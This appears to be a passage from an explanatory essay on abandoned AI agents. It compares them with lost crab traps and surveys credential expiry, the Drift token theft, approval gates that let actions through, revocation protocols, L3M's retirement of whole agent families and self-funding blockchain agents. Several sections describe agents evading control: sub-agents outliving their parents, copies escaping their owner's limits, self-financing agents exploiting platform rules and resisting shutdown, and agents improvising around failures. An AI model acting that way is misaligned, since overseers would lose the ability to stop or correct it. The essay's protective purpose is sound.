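Salesforce's rules add two defences against this. With refresh token rotation, each refresh token works once and the login server replaces it. If a thief and the real program hold the same token, whichever uses it second gets an error. Either the thief loses access, or the real program stops working and somebody may investigate. This protects a busy program better than a dormant one, because a dormant program doesn't use the token, so it neither invalidates the thief's copy nor gets an error after the thief uses it. The second defence, a list of approved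 network addresses, also protects dormant programs, because Salesforce refuses a refresh token that arrives from any other address.

The amount of harm that expiry prevents is unknown. The forum's ballot lists expected benefits without measuring any, and Salesforce and Zendesk give reasons for their limits but no figures on misuse. No study cited here measures harm before and after a service introduced expiry. Crab researchers compared traps with and without cord, partly using estimates, but credentials lack even that kind of comparison. The case for expiry rests on how credentials work and on incidents in which old ones did damage.

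### The theft of the Drift tokens

The best-documented of these incidents involved Drift, an AI chat agent that firms put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to their Salesforce accounts, and each connection gave Drift a token. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025 an intruder had access to the online account where Salesloft kept its source code, and then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the customers' tokens.

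According to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves used the tokens to export large volumes of data from firms' Salesforce accounts from at least 8 to 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that Drift held for Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

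Salesloft was still running Drift, and most of the firms were presumably still using it, so it was not an orphan. Shorter lifetimes alone would have done little for those firms. The known exports took 11 days, well inside a 30-day limit, and the thieves had refresh tokens, so they could have replaced any access token that expired. The list of approved addresses would probably have helped more. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, while much of the malicious traffic came from rented cloud computers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts.

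At one victim, the security firm SpyCloud, access had outlived its purpose. *Salesloft Drift Incident*, published by SpyCloud, describes the company as a former customer of both Salesloft and Drift. Drift's token for SpyCloud's Salesforce account still worked, and SpyCloud cut it off only after being notified of the theft. By then the thieves had probably reached SpyCloud's customer records, though the company believes they got no consumer data.

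A fixed end date between SpyCloud's departure and August would have protected the company. A 30-day idle limit might not have, because Drift's servers may have kept copying records from the account after SpyCloud left, and each copy would have restarted the 30 days. Neither Google's report nor Mandiant's summary gives the number of former customers among the other victims, so SpyCloud's case may be rare or common.

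The clean-up shows why revocation is a poor substitute for expiry. Salesloft could cancel all the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself. For connections that used an ordinary API key (a fixed string that a program sends to prove who it is), customers had to revoke the key themselves in each outside service. A firm that had forgotten about its Drift connection had no reason to check for a key to revoke.

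Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. The thieves searched the exported records for passwords, tokens to the data-storage service Snowflake and long-term keys to Amazon's cloud. People paste such keys into support requests and notes, where they can sit for years. A key with a 30-day life would usually have expired before anyone found it there, so expiry can limit the damage from a theft even when it doesn't prevent it.

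Context AI's Office Suite let users authorise AI agents to act in their other applications. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company found an intruder in its cloud servers in March 2026 and shut down the servers and the product. In April it learned that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown, and had apparently used one to enter the Google Workspace (email and documents) of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the product every permission it requested.

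Context AI does not say whether the intruder used Vercel's token before or after the shutdown. Either way, closing the servers would not by itself have cancelled the tokens, because the service that issues a token controls whether it still works. A developer who shuts down an abandoned agent can likewise leave its credentials working.

### How an orphaned agent renews itself

Suppose the wholesale firm's orders database applies Salesforce's 30-day idle limit with rotation. At nine every Monday, the invoice agent sends its refresh token to the login server and receives an access token for the morning's work, along with a new refresh token valid for another 30 days. The agent normally uses the new refresh token seven days later, so it would have to miss four Mondays in a row before it lost access.

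None of this changes when the analyst leaves. After three years, the agent has renewed its access about 156 times, and every token it held has expired or gone out of use as the rules require. An auditor who checked the firm's credentials would find no permanent keys, although the suppliers would still be getting complaints.

Under the same rule, the refresh token for the finance team's quarterly reporting agent expires about 61 days before the next report is due. Because the limit measures use, it cuts off the agent that somebody looks after and leaves the abandoned one connected. Nintex's *Action required* (2026), a notice from a workflow software company, warned customers in August that Salesforce connections they used less than once in 30 days might need a person to authorise them again.

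A program can easily get around the problem, as Salesforce's rules mention, by exchanging its refresh token before the 30 days are up to get another 30. The finance team could set a timer to do this every night. Its agent would then keep working until the next quarter, but it would also keep working after the whole team had left. The timer would keep the token from expiring, much as preservative, which Washington bans, would keep escape cord from rotting.

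An idle limit is still useful, even though it can't cut off orphaned agents that remain active. An agent left over from a trial, with no timer or schedule, loses its access after a month, and a stranger who later finds its webhook can start it but can't make it do much. The limit would also have cut off the long-idle agents that Arrakis counted, unless something else was using or renewing their credentials.

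### Making a person confirm

The obvious remedy is to let software replace tokens as often as needed, but only until a fixed date that a person has to extend. Suppose the orders database emails the analyst every 90 days to confirm that the invoice agent should continue, and cuts the agent off if the analyst doesn't reply. If the analyst leaves 20 days after the last confirmation, the next request goes to a closed email account, and the agent stops 70 days after the analyst left. In the invented case, the firm moved its orders a few months after the analyst left, so the agent would probably have stopped before sending any false complaints.

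This works only if access ends when no one answers the request. Many firms would instead forward the request to a manager or a central administrator, to avoid cutting off something important. That person may never have heard of the agent, and approving the request is safer for them because a mistaken approval usually has no visible result, while refusing an agent that is still needed breaks something at once.

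A little arithmetic shows how much these approvals matter. Let *T* be the number of days between confirmations, and let *q* be the chance that somebody approves an orphaned agent without looking. An agent that loses its owner at a random moment waits *T*/2 days on average for the next request, and each careless approval gives it another *T*. Its expected life as an orphan is

*T*/2 + *Tq*/(1 − *q*).

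| Chance of approval without looking | Confirmation every 90 days | Confirmation every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 45 days | 15 days |
| **50%** | 135 days | 45 days |
| **90%** | 855 days | 285 days |
| **97%** | 2,955 days | 985 days |

Quarterly confirmation stops the average orphan within five months if half the approvals are careless, but takes more than two years if nine in ten are. Asking more often helps if people take the same care each time, but they may take less care with monthly requests because they have three times as many to handle. If switching from quarterly to monthly requests raised the careless share from 90% to 97%, the average orphan would last 985 days instead of 855.

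The formula assumes that each approval is independent of earlier ones. In practice, the same administrator probably approves the same agents every time, so some orphans would stop at the first request and others would never stop.

The objection is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured *q* for credential renewals. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) studies the stop controls in software for building agents. Khan accepts that automation bias (people's tendency to go along with what a machine proposes) is real, but the study doesn't cover the quality of human decisions or whether approval steps make people less vigilant.

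A better question might lower the rate. An administrator can answer "Renew this agent?" with one click, but has to open the agent's records to answer "How many suppliers did this agent email last Monday?" For the invoice agent, the answer would be all of them, which should worry anyone who read it. Checking the records is closer to hauling a trap, but it takes several minutes per agent. An administrator with four hundred agents could hand the questions to another AI agent, which would put software back in charge of renewal.

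Khan's measurements are also relevant to where the confirmation should happen. Several widely used toolkits for building agents include an approval gate, which is supposed to hold the agent's actions until a person decides. Khan tested five toolkits with such a gate. In all of them, if the agent had started two actions in the same step, the gate held one and let the other go ahead while the person was still deciding. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one toolkit, LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the gate went through during the pause, while none of the 363 actions that depended on the gate did.

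A confirmation that runs inside the agent's own software could fail in a similar way. Running it on the login server that issues the tokens is safer, since an agent can't give itself an extension that the server has refused.

### What continues after a credential expires

Suppose nobody answers the confirmation and the invoice agent's key expires at 9:00 on a Monday morning. At 8:59, the agent hands 300 emails to the firm's mail service, which sends them in batches. The service checks the key when it accepts the emails and does not check it again, so the suppliers still receive their complaints through the morning.

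Khan tested a related problem, in which a program cancels an agent's run while one of the agent's tools is partway through an action. The tests used six toolkits and no AI model. Each test ran a small workflow that wrote a line to a log when an email would have gone out or a payment would have become final. In all six toolkits, the line could still appear after the toolkit had reported the run as cancelled.

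The result depended on details that the agent's users would never see. In the five toolkits written in Python, the late action came from tools that ran on a separate thread, which the main program can't interrupt. Three of those five stopped cleanly when Khan wrote the tool in a form that Python can interrupt. In the sixth, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even an interruptible tool failed to stop cleanly. A deadline set in advance, which is closer to expiry, did not reliably prevent late actions either. Three toolkits reported that time had run out and then let the action finish, and a fourth reported it only after the action was complete.

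Khan showed that late actions can happen, but did not estimate how often they do or test expired credentials. A tool that must present its key again before the final step would fail there if the key had expired. Khan ranks late actions after a cancellation as less severe than the approval fault, because each cancelled run can leave only the one action already under way. That action can still be large, as the batch of 300 emails shows.

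Many agents pass parts of their work to sub-agents, which often have their own credentials and can keep working long after the first agent's key expires. Suppose the invoice agent's key lasts 30 days, and on the last day it obtains a 30-day key for a second agent that chases late replies. The second agent can work until day 60, and if it does the same for a third, the chain runs to day 90. A chain of *n* agents whose keys each last *L* days can remain active for *nL* days. The login server can prevent this by giving every sub-agent's key the same end date as the key used to request it. If sub-agents can renew their own keys, the chain can run indefinitely.

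*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) examines what it would take to prove that an agent's authority has ended. It identifies what each of the usual signs that an agent has stopped can miss. A service may acknowledge a cancellation while the underlying work continues. The agent's process may exit but leave scheduled jobs, webhooks and queued messages behind. Revoking a token stops that token, but not other tokens obtained with it or work that a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang consider expiry a useful way to close off a single credential, provided that the service's clock is trustworthy and the expiry also covers work derived from the credential.

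Cancelling everything downstream would be simpler, but a second department might be using the same reply-chasing agent with its own permission. That department would lose the agent because the first department's analyst had left.

Zhu and Wang's design gives the original grant of authority, such as the analyst's approval of the invoice agent, a version number. To end the grant, a central record raises the number, which stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the old one. They call this the cut. Each service that could carry out an action then puts up a fence, refusing anything with the old number, even work already in its queue. The services report what they had accepted before their fences went up and which messages they had passed on, and a coordinator matches every message sent with one received. A shared sub-agent can carry on only after it formally switches to another permission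 that is still valid.

The coordinator then reaches one of three verdicts: the old authority can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or the evidence is incomplete. If a service doesn't reply, the evidence is incomplete, however long the coordinator waits.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, they scheduled the same action and then tried to stop it in different ways.

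| What the controller did | Late actions that still went through |
|---|---|
| **Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement** | 2 of 2 |
| **Made the cut, with no fence** | 1 of 1 |
| **Made the cut and put up the fence** | 0 of 2 |
| **Made the cut and put up the fence, with a restart or an out-of-date copy of the program** | 0 of 2 |

All 17 cases produced the results Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified. They also prove that the method never declares an agent finished too early if its assumptions hold.

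The fence clearly made the difference in these tests, since a cut without one let the scheduled action through. But everything ran locally with stand-ins for outside services, and the actions were harmless records. The tests show that the logic works, but not whether a real mail provider or cloud company would build the fences. Khan's own remedy, a small program called SoundGate that every action is supposed to pass through, depends on similar cooperation. It blocked all the faults in the study and added about a millisecond per action, but it can't block an action that takes another route.

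Neither remedy can undo effects that have already happened, such as the suppliers reading the emails or the Drift thieves copying the records. Zhu and Wang treat compensation for such effects as a separate job.

The protocol also begins when somebody decides to shut an agent down, and nobody makes that decision for an orphaned agent. An expiry date could in principle trigger it instead, which would be more thorough than letting any single token expire. The coordinator would still need a complete list of the agent's credentials, queues and sub-agents, and someone would have to draw up that list while the agent still had an owner. For the invoice agent, only the analyst knew about the reply-chaser's separate key.

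## Agents and hosted services that shut down when nobody maintains them

When the invoice agent's credentials expire, it loses access to the services that require them, but it keeps running on its rented computer and the firm keeps paying for it. Designers can also build decay into the agent itself or the service that hosts it. They can trigger the shutdown in five main ways, each of which misses some abandoned agents that another would catch.

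| Design | What triggers the stop | An orphan it stops | An orphan it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed lifespan** | A date or running time set at launch | A market-research agent launched for a 90-day project | An agent that a script relaunches whenever it stops |
| **Owner signal** | No check-in from the owner by a deadline | The invoice agent, after the analyst leaves | An agent whose check-ins come from a script |
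| **Inactivity rule** | No runs for a set period | An agent left over from a trial, with its webhook still open | The invoice agent, which runs every Monday |
| **Spending cap** | Costs reach a limit | A forgotten agent stuck in a loop of paid model calls | The invoice agent, if the cap resets every month |
| **Recursive shutdown** | The parent agent stops | The reply-chasing sub-agent, once somebody stops the invoice agent | The invoice agent, which has no parent |

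### Lifespans and owner signals

A lifespan takes effect without any action from the owner after launch. If the firm gives its market-research agent 90 days, the platform ends it on day 90, whether the owner left on day 20 or is still reading the reports. But hosting platforms often restart a program that has crashed, and if each restart resets the clock, an agent that crashes once a month never reaches its limit. The platform therefore has to count from the original launch and keep that date where the agent can't change it.

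With an owner signal, the agent runs only while its owner keeps checking in. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the controls that stop a train if the driver lets go. It works like the 90-day confirmation for the invoice agent's key, except that if the owner stops checking in, the agent shuts down instead of only losing its access.

Owners also go silent when they are ill or on holiday, so the platform has to decide how much silence to tolerate. Suppose it asks for a check-in every week, and an owner who is still looking after the agent misses one request in ten. If the platform stops the agent after *k* misses in a row, an orphan runs for an average of 7(*k* − ½) days. A tended agent stops by mistake, on average, once every

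(1 − 0.1^*k*) / (0.9 × 0.1^*k*) weeks.

| Misses in a row that stop the agent | Average life of an orphan | Average time until a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3.5 days | 10 weeks |
| **2** | 10.5 days | 110 weeks |
| **3** | 17.5 days | 1,110 weeks |

Waiting for the third missed check-in lets the average orphan run two weeks longer but reduces mistaken stops from about five a year to one every 21 years. The real improvement would be smaller because the formula assumes that misses are independent. A three-week holiday causes three in a row unless a colleague can check in instead.

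The signal also has to be about the particular agent. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. Somebody with 88 agents will probably want to send one weekly signal for all of them. That would show that the owner is still around, but not that anyone has looked at a given agent or still wants it.

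### Inactivity rules and spending caps

A rule that shuts down agents that haven't run recently has the same fault as an idle limit on a token. Abandoned agents that run often stay on, while a reporting agent that runs once a quarter is cut off. A platform can avoid this by checking for recent maintenance instead. In 2025, GitHub, where developers store code and can schedule it to run, switched off scheduled jobs in public projects after 60 days without activity in the project. An agent that ran every morning from a public project would therefore stop if nobody changed anything there for two months.

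That resembles hauling a trap more than a count of runs would. But the rule covered only public projects, and a firm would normally keep its invoice agent in a private one. Developers have also published small tools that make an empty change to a project every few weeks to keep its scheduled jobs running.

A spending cap is built-in decay only if it limits the total, because a monthly cap resets without anyone looking at the agent. If each Monday's run costs the firm $2, the invoice agent spends about $9 a month. A cap of $50 a month would never stop it, but a cap of $50 in total would stop it after 25 Mondays. The difference hardly matters for a runaway agent, since one that spends $2 a minute would reach either cap in 25 minutes.

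Even a total spending limit becomes weaker as prices fall. If the same weekly run cost 20 cents, the $50 would last 250 weeks, almost five years. A firm that wants a budget to act as a timer has to lower it whenever computing gets cheaper, or also set an expiry date.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a budget stopped an agent. Many of the OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, stopped at about the same time, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives no definite cause.

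### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Whoever stops a parent agent may not know that it has started sub-agents. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute treat this as a distinct kind of failure in their August 2026 framework. They recommend that a parent signal its sub-agents to shut down whenever it shuts down, and that agents have a time limit so that orphaned sub-agents stop on their own. They also recommend that the platform cap the number of sub-agents, the computing they use and how often they call other services.

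Reid and colleagues class the signal as prevention and the other controls as recovery. This makes sense because a parent that crashes may never send the signal, and a time limit works without it. The caps may not stop an orphan, but they limit what it can do while it runs. Reid and colleagues don't recommend a particular lifespan or give figures on how often these controls work.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that shuts down whole families of agents. L3M stores each agent as a set of records in Git, which programmers use to keep files and their history. One record holds the agent's permissions and budget, others hold its memory and work, and a shared ledger lists every agent and its parent. A running agent also has a "body", the paper's term for the agent's directory on some computer.

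To retire an agent, L3M deletes the body and the record of permissions, after which nothing can run as that agent again. It also retires any descendants, starting with the most distant. If the invoice agent had started the reply-chaser inside L3M, and the reply-chaser had started a translator, L3M would retire the translator, then the reply-chaser and finally the invoice agent. With this order, a computer failure halfway through would create no new orphans, because every surviving agent would still have its parent. L3M can use the ledger to find the descendants, so it doesn't rely on the parent to report them.

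A retired agent's log and work remain, so people can still find out what it did. A later step, which Eisenach and colleagues call collecting, deletes the agent's inbox and some other records.

L3M can also prevent sub-agents from outliving their task. A person or parent agent can give an agent permission to start only temporary children, which L3M retires as soon as the call that started them returns. A background program on each computer retires longer-lived agents once their lifetime is over. Agents that sleep until something happens, such as a reply arriving, can wake only a limited number of times for each condition they are waiting on.

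Every child's budget is a loan from its parent. If a parent with 100 units lends 30 to one child and 20 to another, it has 50 left, and L3M refuses a further loan of 60. After any round of lending,

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's original limit).

The family therefore can't gain spending power by adding members. Eisenach and colleagues have a computer-checked proof of this for one round of loans, but not yet for a long run in which children return what they borrowed and parents lend it out again.

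The agent at the top of the family is harder to deal with because it gets its permissions from a person. If that person leaves without setting a lifetime, the background program can keep waking the agent for new messages until its budget runs out. Retirement also can't undo anything that has already left the computer. If the invoice agent had set up a scheduled job with another cloud company, that job would keep running after L3M retired the whole family. Eisenach and colleagues tested how well L3M's agents completed computing tasks, so their experiments don't show how retirement would work on agents that people had abandoned.

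### Where nobody can enforce a limit

L3M can retire an agent because it controls the agent's records and the computer it runs on. Reid and colleagues contrast this with open environments, where agents from many owners meet on public infrastructure and no central authority sets the rules. If an agent there copied itself onto computers outside its owner's control, the owner's time limits might not apply to the copies, and nobody would have the authority to shut them all down. The owner might believe it had retired the agent while the copies, which Reid and colleagues call a "shadow population", kept acting, possibly in ways that others could trace back to the owner.

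Reid and colleagues mean this as a warning about what could happen. They mostly suggest measures a firm has to take before launch: capping the agent's spending and the number of copies, and using a model that isn't capable enough to keep itself going. Short-lived credentials would help less than they do inside a firm, because long-running agents would constantly need new ones. If a failure spread across several platforms, their operators would have to cooperate to stop it, and Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought them together to arrange this.

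An earlier proposal would have made the limit travel with the agent. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, a podcast episode (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), discusses a suggestion by Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, that agents should pause after a certain number of steps until a person revives them. He took the idea from internet traffic, where every packet of data carries a number called its "time to live". Each router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and the packet is discarded when the number reaches zero, so a misdirected packet can't circle for ever. Zittrain also suggested that agents carry labels identifying them as agents, and a label that allowed a million steps would be a reason to look more closely.

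Since then, labels have made more progress than step limits. Reid and colleagues list Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that lets websites tell agents from people when both the website and the agent use it. They also describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets merchants and banks see that an agent made a purchase. Neither stops an abandoned agent, whereas L3M's lifetimes and budgets do, but only inside L3M. No shared step count that follows an agent between companies' services appears to be in use.

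Such a count would also be harder to enforce than Zittrain's comparison suggests. Routers subtract from a packet's count, so the packet can't change it. For agents, the services they use would have to subtract each step and refuse any agent with none left. They would also have to refuse unlabeled agents, or an agent could escape the limit by not carrying a label.

### Decay that nobody planned

Even a lost crab trap without escape cord stops fishing when some other part fails. Orphaned agents also break without anyone planning it, because the things they depend on change.

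The hosting bill is the most obvious of these. If the card that pays for the invoice agent expires, the hosting company will probably suspend the agent's computer eventually. But a large firm may pay for all its computing centrally, so the agent's few dollars get paid along with everything else. An owner can also pay far in advance, and Zittrain pointed out that somebody could buy ten years of computing, much as people reserve a web address for ten years. A regular subscription at least needs the owner's attention from time to time and leaves payment records that can identify them, but a prepaid agent can run for years after its owner has lost interest.

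AI companies also retire old models. In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Once the model was retired, requests to it would fail, and an agent tied to it would stop at once. However, developers can often request a model by a general name that always points to a recent version. An agent set up this way keeps running, but on a model that nobody has tested it with.

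Agents can also stop working when an interface they depend on is withdrawn. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that in a year it would shut down its Assistants API, an interface that developers used to build agents. Agents that relied on it would need new code. In one respect, this works better as built-in decay than most expiry dates do, because an automatic timer can't postpone it and somebody has to work on the agent itself. But a coding agent that a firm has assigned to keep its software running could now do that work, moving the invoice agent to the new interface without anyone asking whether the firm still wanted it.

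Nobody seems to have measured how long orphaned agents last before one of these failures stops them. The timing depends on other companies' business decisions, so two forgotten agents in the same firm could last for very different periods. A firm can't rely on unplanned decay the way a fishery can rely on cotton cord to rot within a few months.

### When only part of an agent fails

Unplanned decay rarely disables every part of an agent at once, and a half-broken agent can do more harm than a working one. If the invoice agent loses its access to email, it can't bother any suppliers, but if it loses only the orders database, it can still email them without order data. If it loses only the address it reports errors to, it works as before, but nobody hears about its mistakes.

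AI agents make this problem worse because they don't always stop when something breaks. The flexibility that makes them useful can also help them work around decay. An ordinary script that can't open a database usually crashes, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. Reid and colleagues explain that an AI agent's loop lets it try different strategies in response to what happens. Language models also tend to make up answers. An invoice agent that couldn't open the orders database might instead use an old spreadsheet of orders it found in the invoice folder.

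Designers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how a program should treat a failure. Eisenach and colleagues describe a program that asks a sub-agent a question about an untrusted web page and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". If the sub-agent fails, takes too long or replies with anything else, the program records "unclear". Similarly, the invoice agent could stop its run before sending any emails if the database is unavailable or if no invoice matches any order that week.

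L3M also restricts agents that nobody is watching. A second model reviews risky commands, and if it and the agent still disagree after discussing a command, L3M refers the command to a person. In an unattended session, L3M blocks the command by default. An orphan would therefore lose only its disputed commands. In Eisenach and colleagues' tests, only 2.4% of reviewed commands ended in such a disagreement, so this default would restrict most orphans very little. Routine emails to known suppliers might well pass the review even if every complaint in them was wrong.

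A partly broken agent is safer than a working one if it can no longer act, but it is often more dangerous if it can still act and has lost only the information or supervision that kept its actions sensible. Unplanned decay can remove any of these first. A firm can find out how its own agents would fail by deliberately causing faults while somebody is still there to watch. Reid and colleagues recommend cutting off services, delaying replies and feeding agents corrupted results, then checking whether the system contains the fault or makes it worse. For the invoice agent, the firm could disconnect the database, the email and the error reports one at a time on a test copy.

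### Agents that pay for their own hosting

An agent that earns enough to cover its running costs won't shut down because of an unpaid bill. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) discusses agents that run on blockchains, which are shared records kept by thousands of independent computers so that no single operator can alter them or switch them off. Its real-world example is Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Spore.fun's agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to fund their running costs, and produce successor agents. They run on secure hardware that can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed the agent can't copy them or sign on its behalf.

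How long such an agent lasts depends on the gap between its costs and its income. With a balance of *B*, daily costs of *c* and a smaller daily income of *r*, the money lasts for

*B* / (*c* − *r*) days.

An agent that starts with $300, costs $10 a day and earns $4 a day will run out of money in 50 days. If it earns $9 a day, it will last 300 days, and if it earns $10, it will never run out. A cap on total spending could still stop it, but only if the cap counted spending from the agent's earnings as well as from the owner's deposit.

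Running out of money is therefore a poor safeguard, because it stops unprofitable agents whether or not they do harm and leaves profitable ones running. Hu and Fangting argue that the market also changes the surviving agents, because an agent that nobody corrects tends to keep whatever behaviour brings in money, even if its owner never intended it. They cite an earlier study of Spore.fun, which recorded agents exploiting the rules of the platforms they used and descendants diverging in behaviour. Some agents survived and others died out. An agent that survives this way uses its earnings to keep running, a little like a self-baiting trap in which each catch helps to attract the next.

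The successors of Spore.fun agents are also harder to shut down than L3M's children. An L3M child runs on a loan from its parent and retires when the parent does. Each Spore.fun agent has its own wallet, so a successor that earns enough can keep running after its parent runs out of money.

An agent with an empty wallet can't pay for its next transaction, so it freezes. Hu and Fangting call this bankruptcy rather than death, because anyone could revive the agent by sending it money, even decades later. Their paper is speculative design, built around an imaginary future standard for inheriting ownerless agents, and no one has tested the claim over decades. It follows from how blockchains work, because the agent's account and history last as long as other people keep the chain running. But the agent also needs a model and a computer, and during a long freeze a company could retire the model,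 or the hardware holding the agent's sealed keys could fail.

Until something like that happens, a frozen Spore.fun agent can still have its keys, its social media accounts and any successors that earn their own money. By contrast, L3M deletes a retired agent's permissions, so nobody can restart it by topping up its budget.

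## Who owns an abandoned trap or agent, and who may stop it

A lost crab pot may still belong to the crabber who lost it, and fishery rules limit who else may pull it up. An abandoned agent usually has a legal owner too, often the firm that pays its bills. But several other companies share control of the agent and any of them could stop it, although possibly none of them knows that it should be stopped.

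### Marks that float away

Fisheries identify a pot mainly by its buoy. In a February 2026 proposal, the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife defined the "buoy brand" for unattended commercial shellfish gear as a unique set of characters that the department has approved and registered. The brand must be visible on the surface buoy. Under the old rule, buoys in the Puget Sound spot shrimp fishery identified the licence holder and the vessel. The proposal replaced those details with an "S" followed by a number from the department. A passer-by learns less from the number than from a name, but the department can look it up.

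The mark is on the buoy, which is the part of the gear that is easiest to lose. If the line breaks, the buoy drifts away and nothing identifies the pot on the bottom, unless the crabber also tagged the pot itself. If the line is too short for the depth, the buoy stays attached but is pulled under water.

Each of Washington's coastal crab boats must also carry a system that records its position at least once a minute and the pressure in its hauling gear at least every ten seconds. Together, these records show where the crew has pulled up pots. If someone found an unmarked pot, the records could in principle help to narrow down who owns it.

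Escape cord rots whether or not the pot is marked, so the crabs can leave before anyone has identified the pot's owner.

### Who may pull up a lost pot

Washington bans people from setting, maintaining or operating commercial crab pots in a closed area or season, except under a gear recovery permit. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 220-340-490* allows the state to grant these permits on the coast from 1 May to 15 September, when the primary season closes, and again after that date. The permits let licensed coastal Dungeness crabbers recover pots that remain in the ocean and "belong to state licensed fishers". The wording implies that a pot left behind is still somebody's property. A permit also helps an enforcement officer tell recovery from theft when a boat is carrying other people's pots.

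Oregon lets finders keep derelict crab pots under conditions set out in the Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Get Involved to Clean Up Derelict Crab Gear Now!* (2026). Crabbers had to remove all their gear from the water by 14 August 2026. From the next day until the end of October, any commercially licensed vessel could bring in any amount of derelict crab gear, but could not keep or sell it. Between 31 August and 9 October, crews with a special permit could keep or sell the gear they recovered once they had documented it.

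The department strongly encouraged permit holders to offer each pot to its previous owner first, but they did not have to return any. It posted the recovery records online so owners could get in touch. An owner who missed the August deadline had 17 days before anyone else could lawfully keep the pot. Owners could also ask for an exemption in cases of hardship, such as death, permanent disability or the loss of the vessel.

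Letting finders keep the pots gives them a reason to look, and the short delay protects owners who are merely late. Recovery crews can't help with pots that nobody finds, but rotting cord still opens those.

### What each party sees when an analyst leaves

A crew can haul up a whole trap, but no single company holds all of the wholesale firm's invoice agent. Suppose the analyst who built it leaves on a Friday. On Monday the agent runs as usual, and each party sees only part of it. The division would depend on the contracts, since a model provider may have promised not to read its customers' data, but a typical one might look like this.

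| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| **The analyst** | Nothing any more, but remembers what the agent is for and that the reply-chaser has its own key | Nothing |
| **The firm** | The card bill, the agent's sent emails and, eventually, annoyed suppliers | Everything it knows about |
| **The hosting company** | A rented computer that is busy every Monday, and whether the firm pays for it | The computer |
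| **The issuer of the database key** | Each request for access to the orders | Further access to the orders |
| **The model provider** | The invoices and instructions that the agent sends to the model | The agent's use of the model |
| **The mail service** | The emails, and how many go to whom | Outgoing email |
| **The suppliers** | The complaints they receive | Delivery to their own inboxes |

At least five of these parties could stop the agent or most of what it does. But recognizing that it is abandoned requires knowing both that the analyst has left and that the agent is still running, and different parties know these two facts. The personnel department knows about the departure but not about the agent. The model provider may be able to read every complaint the agent drafts, but it doesn't know who works at the firm. To each outside company, the agent looks like a paying customer's working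 software.

Those companies also have little reason to investigate. A hosting company that shut down machines on suspicion would soon lose customers, so it normally waits until the firm asks or stops paying. The suppliers have the most reason to act but the least power, because a supplier that blocks the emails protects only itself.

If one of them telephones the firm, it should first cut off the agent's email, because the agent does its harm by email, and then shut down the computer. The reply-chaser would keep running after both steps if it were on another computer with its own email access.

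An administrator who deliberately shuts down an agent can still leave part of it working. In Microsoft's system, an agent can have a user account, with a mailbox and a presence in the Teams chat program, and a separate identity that it uses to obtain tokens. Rencore, a software vendor, warns that disabling the user account leaves the identity working. The agent can then still act through permissions granted to it directly, although an administrator who saw the closed mailbox might think the agent was gone.

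### Tying an agent to someone who can answer for it

The suppliers would be better off if they could find out who was responsible for the emails. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to a particular agent or its actions. The paper compares this to the number plates and registries that connect cars with drivers. Each running copy of an agent may need its own link, because copies of the same software can have different users and behave differently.

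The identity does not have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only for good reason, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues also propose agent IDs, which would contain information about a particular copy of an agent. An ID might include certificates stating which tools the agent can use and how much it may do without approval.

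Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identity binding can fail, because people can strip identifying data from an agent's output and some online accounts lead only to a pseudonym. They don't think every agent should be bound to a real identity, since a store of real identities is a target for thieves and less anonymity could put whistleblowers at risk.

With orphaned agents, the link can also go out of date. If the firm had bound the invoice agent to the analyst, a supplier who traced the complaints would reach someone who could no longer act on them. Chan and colleagues point out that a manager or the employer might share responsibility with the employee. A link to the firm would last longer than one to the analyst and would give the supplier somebody to sue, but it would not put anyone in charge of reading the agent's emails.

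### Sponsors in Microsoft's directory

Microsoft already sells a system that records who is responsible for each agent. Many firms manage their employees' accounts in its Entra directory, and Entra Agent ID adds accounts for AI agents. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owner, who looks after its settings and credentials, from its sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the firm still needs it. Every new agent identity must have at least one sponsor, which can be a person or certain kinds of group. Owners are optional and can be programs.

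If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the employee automatically becomes the sponsor. Every such agent therefore has a sponsor from the start, but the sponsor will often be the person who built it, so the firm loses both builder and sponsor when that person leaves.

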